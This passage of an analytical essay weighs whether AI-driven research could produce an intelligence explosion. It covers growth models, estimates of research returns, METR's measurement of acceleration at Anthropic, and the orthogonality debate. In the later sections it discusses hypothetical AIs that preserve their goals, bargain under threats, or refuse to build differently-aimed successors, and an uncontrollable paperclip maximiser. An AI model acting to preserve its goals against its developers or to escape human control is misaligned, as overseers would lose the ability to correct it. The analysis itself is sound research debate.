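Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because more efficient software gives a company more researchers without making any of them cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the model assumes that AI does all the research. Copies of one AI might also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, which would lower λ.

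Human population growth was a loop like this, and it ran away, at least for a time. When Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially, Christiano replied in a comment that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over a million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, which means a g of about 2 in the growth equation.

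Growth accelerated because a larger population had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, even though ideas hadn't run out, when families in richer countries had fewer children and better technology no longer brought more researchers. An AI company's feedback loop could end the same way if, for example, more efficient software stopped leading to more research.

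### How short can a generation get?

The growth equation assumes that capability improves continuously, but AI companies build one model and then use it to help build the next. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time spent building each new model. He shows that generation time determines whether capability can go to infinity, however large each improvement is.

If g = 2 and k is 1 a year, capability in the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² to the capability of the last, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million. Only five generations fit into five years, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, but capability still grows more than three-millionfold in that time.

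Ord proves that a true singularity, in which capability passes every finite level before some date, has two requirements:

1. Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time.
2. Their improvements must add up without limit.

The first condition is much harder to meet, because generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly. If generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their lengths form the harmonic series. The first ten years then contain more than 12,000 generations, but no finite period contains infinitely many. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Even improvements that shrink like the terms of the harmonic series would then add up to a singularity.

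The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the second kind in 1985. Each time AIs that do research double the speed of computers, they run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, computing speed becomes infinite after four years, as in Yudkowsky's example.

Training a new model or making a new chip always takes some time. Suppose Solomonoff's generations can't get shorter than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and make computers 32 times as fast. Each later generation takes one month and doubles speed again, so growth continues exponentially, at about 4,000-fold a year, but the doubling time stops shrinking.

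Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of self-improvement must take. An AI could rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but this would improve only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Developing better ways of training models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

He therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The final level might be well below the physical limit of intelligence, for instance because the AI lacks data for some skills.

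A minimum generation time rules out an intelligence explosion in the sense of infinite capability in a finite time, but Ord's theorem still allows one in the sense of a period of accelerating progress. Ord considers even a constant tenfold speed-up dangerous, since it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a different equation:

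rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If the system does its own research, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence I, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Speed of progress | g | Growth of intelligence |
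|---|---|---|---|
| Falls like 1/I | I² | 2 | Hyperbolic, with an asymptote |
| Stays the same | I | 1 | Exponential |
| Rises like √I | √I | 0.5 | Like the square of time |
| Rises like I | Constant | 0 | Linear |

Bostrom argued for the first row from the history of computing. Suppose a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort. The same effort adds one unit in the first period, two in the second and four in the third, so recalcitrance must be falling like 1/I. Once the system takes over its own research, effort also grows with its intelligence. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

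Thorstad objects that capacity isn't intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that research effort had to grow to make up for the eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

The first objection is a good one, but the second is weaker than it seems, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement and the later doublings added far more units. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Even with 18 times the effort per doubling, the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, g would have been about 1.8, so a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with a growth exponent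 well above 1. Bostrom's argument fails because doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of research it does.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues for the case in the last row of the table. A system might make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer and longer for the rest. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall admits this isn't decisive, since he gives no evidence that recalcitrance rises at that rate.

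He then tries to work out the recalcitrance of one important skill, prediction. An ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs about which explanations are likely and updates them with data by the rules of probability. It can improve in four ways, and Benthall finds an obstacle to each:

- It can calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
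- It can't improve its prior beliefs just by thinking, because only data can show which ones are wrong.
- It can collect more data, but for that it needs the outside world.

This is a strong argument against a program that becomes superintelligent while sealed inside one computer, but a weaker one against an AI industry that keeps buying chips and collecting data. Accuracy and speed have limits, but we can't infer from this how far away those limits are. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at perfect accuracy, but a system that is far from perfect may have years of easy improvements left.

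### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad thinks that accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is such an unusual prediction that it needs very good evidence, though he doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He gives four reasons to expect a slowdown: ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, growth runs into physical limits, and intelligence rises less than proportionally with computing power.

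The argument from slow steps is the most convincing of the four, because it gives a reason for Ord's minimum generation time. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work in a twelve-month generation but not the other tenth, no generation can take less than about five weeks, though progress could still become ten times as fast.

Physical limits will certainly matter eventually. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count most against an explosion that depends on better hardware. A company that makes its software more efficient can run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, although software must have limits too.

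Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers thought the two differed relatively little in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

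These are fair criticisms, and the first applies to any measurement of the growth exponent, g. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating g from records of AI progress, measuring how much the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. Ord warns that such a measurement can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on what happens at every level of capability, including levels no machine has reached. g could be 1.1 today and fall below 1 next year, or a new method could raise it from 0.8.

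But an explosion can be worth worrying about even if it eventually stops. With g at 1.1 and k at 1 a year, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, and researchers could measure the exponent again after each one.

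## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps a great deal, but nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself. The companies that build the strongest models have the best evidence, and they publish only part of it. Outsiders work with rough public figures, and their conclusions depend heavily on a few numbers they have to guess.

### Estimating the research returns ratio

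The research returns ratio, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown exponentially for some time, we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. A field whose efficiency doubled twice in a year while its research effort doubled once has an r of 2. If effort had instead doubled three times that year, r would be about 0.67.

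Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, so reaching the same capability takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because AI companies' staff and experimental computing have grown at roughly that rate. These figures make r exactly 1, the threshold for acceleration, but only because they chose the same round number for both rates. Other estimates they collect give very different values of r.

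| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training, the figure they use) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, highest estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

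In 2025, Davidson and Eth judged from historical data of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that better algorithms alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration. The two readings are compatible, because better software adds researchers only if AIs do the research.

The historical record comes from a period when computing power was growing very fast, a weakness that better data wouldn't remove. The table's top two rows suggest that new methods help large models more than small ones. If so, some of the progress credited to algorithms also required bigger training runs, and would slow if the runs stopped growing.

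Research effort is also getting harder to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research, effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress would imply a lower r.

### Can scarce computing power stop the loop?

A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for testing their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much this matters.

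They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are. Suppose researchers and computing have equal weight in the formula, and computing stays fixed:

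| σ | Most that research effort can grow with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires an r above 1, as in the model without a computing constraint. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The evidence from drugs and semiconductors supports their doubt. Even so, a σ of 0.8 would allow a very large burst of progress before research effort reached its ceiling.

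Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing equally, they estimated a σ of 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their computing per employee by an even larger factor.

They then counted experiments instead. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and these tests take more computing as the best models grow. If a company has ten times as much computing for research, but its largest training run is also ten times bigger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers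 are useless without extra experiments.

So data from the same companies lead to opposite conclusions depending on what we assume researchers need. Both conclusions have problems. If only total computing mattered, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it reversed the result.

The data behind the experiments estimate are worse. Few figures exist for research computing, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume that the number of large experiments a company could run was constant, and they admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as final training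 runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but with sources this far apart we can hardly know whether it did.

Better researchers also learn more from each experiment. The experiments model includes a number for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests to large models, but Whitfill and Wu hold it fixed. If AI researchers could get the same answers from tests a tenth of the size, the company could run as many useful experiments as before even after its largest training run had grown tenfold.

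Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If research computing stayed fixed, AI would have to shrink the necessary tests at the same pace to keep the number of useful experiments from falling. It couldn't shrink them forever, because a test that is too small may miss effects that appear only in large models. Still, the low estimate of σ is weak evidence about a company whose AI keeps getting better at designing experiments.

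### Three effects multiplied together

Cunningham and colleagues' economic model combines r with two other effects. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

1. More research effort makes software more efficient. This is r.
2. More efficient software makes AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

**If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration can sustain itself.** The product is the strength of the loop.

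They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. That is roughly 15% more research effort per point, which is the threshold in their paper.

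They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. At that level, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6.

METR researchers who worked on the paper describe this calibration as very loose. Its weakest part is the 9%, which comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at about four times in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to a similar staff survey because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

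Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate progress. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That code may not contain eight times as many improvements, and some of it may exist only because code has become easier to write.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, based on spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input reflects how much that input contributes. If 10% of the budget goes on running AI researchers, for example, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to total research effort. Older studies suggest that one point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour, so each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, far below the threshold. If AI labour took half the budget, each point would add 7.5% to 15%, and the top of that range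 is about where the loop becomes self-sustaining.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but it has probably risen quickly, judging by OpenAI's 100-fold increase. The loop could therefore get much stronger even if the models get no smarter, because companies hand more of their research to them.

### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

The loop can also weaken. AI might be unable to do some parts of research, such as choosing which problems are worth working on, and people would then become the bottleneck. Companies might run short of computers for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. They might also run out of good data, although Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most new algorithms get more out of existing data.

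AI may also improve only some of the software a model depends on. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency has almost doubled, but further work on the cheap process can save at most another $500,000. Other parts have little room to improve. If the code that controls the chips already gets 50% of their maximum performance, perfect code could only double it.

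Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the improvements it is good at finding, then slows unless AI also learns to find the others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can clearly specify. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release new versions somewhat faster, but he sees no clear improvement for users. Research also includes work that is hard to specify, such as noticing that a project is heading in the wrong direction. He adds that people's ideas may become more alike if everyone uses similar models.

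The precedent is useful, but it's about software in general. Users' satisfaction is hard to measure, whereas an AI company can measure fairly quickly whether a training method uses less computing power. The METR researchers don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Feedback through chips and money

AI can help to improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research at once, along with the money that pays for them.

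Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can accelerate it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. If only one field improved, its growth would slow down. But if both improve by 1%, research in both speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

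Economic growth adds to the feedback because higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive once the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research but only 5% automation of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

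The simulation shows that an intelligence explosion might need little automation outside software, if its other assumptions are right. One of those assumptions is that software research is fully automated, which is mainly what the sceptics doubt.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that even AI systems that did all the research themselves wouldn't cause an explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the economists' model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts the product of elasticities at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 from the engineers' reports.

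With the values that Cunningham and colleagues use for the other two effects, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that each point on the capability index raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. The spending method gives the same range when AI labour takes 10% of the research budget. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on what share of their research budgets companies spend on AI labour.

Naam also points to how much AI the companies now use. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relation held throughout, each doubling of token use would have increased experiments per researcher by about 7%. A chart of OpenAI's data reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that spending on AI for the median researcher also rose, from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a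 day in late August.

These returns are very poor, but they measure the number of experiments rather than research progress. The number of experiments depends on how many chips are free to run them. If researchers used the extra tokens to choose better experiments, or to write the code for larger ones, the benefit would not show up in the count. They may also have used many of the tokens on work of little value, since people who have just been given a powerful tool tend to try it on everything.

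Naam also cites the difficulty of real research. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from coding benchmarks.

He also says that progress requires exponentially more resources, and that Anthropic itself reports having needed more powerful AI to maintain its pace. An AI that does half of a company's research hasn't sped it up if the research has become twice as hard. But a steady pace while research gets harder is a sign that AI is contributing, so it doesn't show whether the loop is weak.

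Naam expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology has, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Do a million agents help?

If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that the extra researchers would mostly solve the same problems faster. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents brought rapidly shrinking gains on harder problems, and sometimes the gains stopped.

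Simple probability suggests why. If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and a hundred agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each agent's chance is one in a million, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds is about 0.01%. Copies of the same model don't try independently, so on problems they all fail for the same reason, a million copies may do no better than one.

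*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the AI blog Interconnects, similarly argues that more agents bring more repetition and friction, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

In Jones's model of research, λ measures this loss. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast. If λ is 0.3, they make progress only eight times as fast, and r, which is λ divided by β, is half as large. Evidence that agents duplicate each other's work is therefore evidence for a lower r, and estimates of r based on human researchers may be too high.

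However, an AI company has thousands of separate questions about data, training and chips, so agents can divide these among themselves instead of all working on one hard problem. Large teams can also solve at least some very hard problems. According to the introduction to Naam's post, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One success doesn't show how much the size of the team contributed, but it makes a general limit on teams of agents less plausible.

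The experiments also test copies of a fixed model. In a self-improvement loop, each generation would have both more agents and better ones, and a better model might easily solve a problem that a million copies of the old one couldn't.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, which sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

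METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing METR's data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

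METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions, but they say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The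 80% is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw the data.

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reads the report as showing no strong diminishing returns and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

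### Twice as fast without running away

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that more staff and more chips would by themselves raise capability by ten points a year, and that the strength of the loop is 0.5. The ten points speed up research enough to add five more, those five add two and a half, and so on, for a total of 20. In general, a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by

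1 / (1 − s).

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. A loop with a strength of 0.4 would be enough to produce that, and even METR's highest estimate, 2.9, would require a strength of only 0.6. METR's results are therefore consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop isn't self-sustaining.

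Naam's figure is harder to reconcile with METR's. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11% to 25% faster, which is near the bottom of METR's range. He published his estimate more than a month before METR's assessment. If METR is right about both the speed and the cause, the loop is several times stronger than he estimated, though he may still be right that it can't yet sustain itself.

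But the formula gives the pace once it has settled, and Anthropic's may still be rising. If the loop's strength were above 1, the pace would also pass through 1.9 as it rose. Distinguishing a weak loop from a strong one would therefore take a series of measurements rather than one, and staff and computing would have to keep growing no faster than before. The pace would level off if the loop were weak and keep rising if it were strong.

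An experiment could give an answer sooner. Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one that scores five points lower on the capability index, with equal staff and computing. If each point raised productivity by the threshold of 15%, the teams with the newer model would get about twice as much research done. At 9% per point they would get 54% more done, and on Naam's figures 8% to 16% more.

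The company would have to count improvements to its models, not lines of code. It would also have to stop faster teams from borrowing computing power from slower ones, because in a real acceleration every team would speed up at once and none would have any to spare.

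## Do arguments for runaway self-improvement assume a machine that is clever but brittle?

Some arguments for runaway self-improvement do assume a clever but brittle machine, but Good's doesn't. Some critics say these arguments describe a machine that can redesign itself but is foolish enough to pursue something trivial, such as making paperclips. That weakness affects whether an intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe, but has little bearing on whether one would happen. Others say that AI excels where a computer can check the answer but lacks the judgement that open-ended research needs. That weakness could stop an explosion, and recent models show signs of it.

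### A genius that makes paperclips

In the standard example, someone gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns the world, including its people, into paperclips. Many readers find this hard to believe because they expect anything that clever to notice that paperclips aren't worth it.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this doubt into a logical objection. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

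1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people couldn't control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first (everything the human mind can do, only better) and instrumental intelligence in the second (skill at finding ways to reach a given goal). If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

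Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, so a far greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The best Go programs easily beat people but endanger nobody, because they process only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the wider world. It might work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this way would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

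### Knowing that a goal is odd

The second premise is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but doesn't expect reflection to change that goal. If the paperclip machine considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because that is its only standard. It would make billions by keeping its goal and hardly any by switching, so it would keep its goal.

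Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds, along with the machine, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal. The machine would accept, because that leads to more paperclips.

He gives a similar answer about the Go program. It can consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad even if the program still won as many games. But if "bad" means "fewer games won", the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine is better at rejecting false claims.

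People also keep desires after learning where they came from. Someone can know that humans like sugar because it was scarce for their ancestors, and still like sugar. People who give it up usually do so because they want something else, such as good health. A machine with only one final goal would have no other final goal to give it up for.

One reply is that some goals may be better than others, whatever anyone wants. A superintelligence might discover this, but the discovery would change its behaviour only if it also motivated the machine. Immanuel Kant thought moral insight brings motivation with it, while David Hume thought a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom says Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis doesn't require it. Müller and Cannon want defenders of the argument to state and justify their assumptions on this question, and Häggström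 admits that it remains unsettled.

The thesis also risks becoming true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't show which kind of machine AI companies are likely to build.

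*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that people defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then reason as if it were likely. The complaint is fair when the orthogonality thesis is the only evidence offered. Häggström has the stronger logical argument, because a machine can understand that its goal is odd and still have no reason to drop it. But the thesis allows for kind machines as well as hostile ones, so it doesn't show how probable either is.

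### An explosion doesn't need a foolish goal

Good's argument is about the ability to design machines and doesn't depend on what the machines want. He mentioned their attitude to people only when he added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Häggström lists self-improvement among the subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal changed from making paperclips to protecting ecosystems would still benefit from being more intelligent. An AI without lasting goals could also take part in an intelligence explosion if a company asked it to make the next model better.

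Goals could still affect how far self-improvement goes. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, the blogger Alexander Kruel points out that a rational machine might do better to use the intelligence it already has than to increase it. Suppose it has a job that will take ten years. If it can double its speed with one year of research, it will finish after six years. If the research takes six years, it will finish after eleven, so it should skip the research. A company that sells AI has no such reason to stop, because it earns more from each better model.

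A machine determined to keep its goal might even slow self-improvement. By Häggström's reasoning, it should avoid building a successor with a different goal, so it might refuse to build one until it knew how to pass its own goal on. A wise machine might also refuse because an explosion seemed too dangerous. So an explosion doesn't require a foolish machine, though a wiser one might prevent it.

### Can a mind handle its own complexity?

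Kruel also questions competence, asking how we know that any intelligence can handle its own complexity efficiently when many people can't handle the complexity of a worm's brain. He compares intelligence to a searchlight that helps us find things we didn't know we were missing. An explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery. Economists use the research returns ratio to make the same comparison between research ability and the difficulty of finding new ideas, but Kruel gives no measurement to show which is growing faster.

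A machine may not have to understand itself to improve itself. Natural selection improved brains without anyone understanding how they worked. AI researchers often improve neural networks by trying changes and keeping those that work, although they can't explain most of what the networks compute. This method needs only a reliable way to tell a better version from a worse one.

Kruel also thinks that intelligence depends on luck for real novelty as much as evolution does. But a laboratory can improve its chances by running more experiments. If one experiment in a thousand leads to something new, a laboratory that runs ten times as many should make ten times as many discoveries, provided that it can pay for the experiments and recognise the discoveries.

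He also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero later did, though chess is an easy case for the same reason Go is.

One of his commenters thinks returns to better design might fall quickly, because designing circuit boards involves a version of the travelling salesman problem. The task in that problem is to find the shortest route through many cities, and no known method solves every case quickly. The commenter allows that the cases engineers face may be much easier. Engineers also don't need perfect answers, and they can already find near-perfect routes through almost two million cities.

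### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts that models already help to improve themselves but expects much of the gain to be lost. He says an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep improving themselves, each model brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three assumptions.

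Much of this friction arises because automated research is narrow. An agent can lower one measure of a model's error by trying thousands of small changes, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers also have to make many ideas work together without making anything worse. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate model design, and says it never changed his job.

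People also run out of instructions to give AI agents. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to reach the same limit before long. This prediction is the weakest part of his case, because the human limit comes partly from short working days and slow reading, which don't constrain AI managers.

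His most important distinction is between improving the current kind of model and finding a new kind. AI may become extremely good at the first, while the next big change, such as models that keep learning after their release, still requires a different sort of idea. If so, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast fits the predicted speed-up, but it's too early to test whether a slowdown will follow.

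In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. A fixed training method can produce better and better agents without improving itself. To show that self-improvement is recursive in their sense, researchers would have to show that the improver gets better at producing improvements.

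The way companies train models gives some reason to expect uneven abilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. This has worked very well for mathematics and code, but there is no comparable check on whether a research question was worth asking. Salvaggio concludes that gains in mathematics and code needn't carry over to judging research questions.

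### Trying to rediscover a training method

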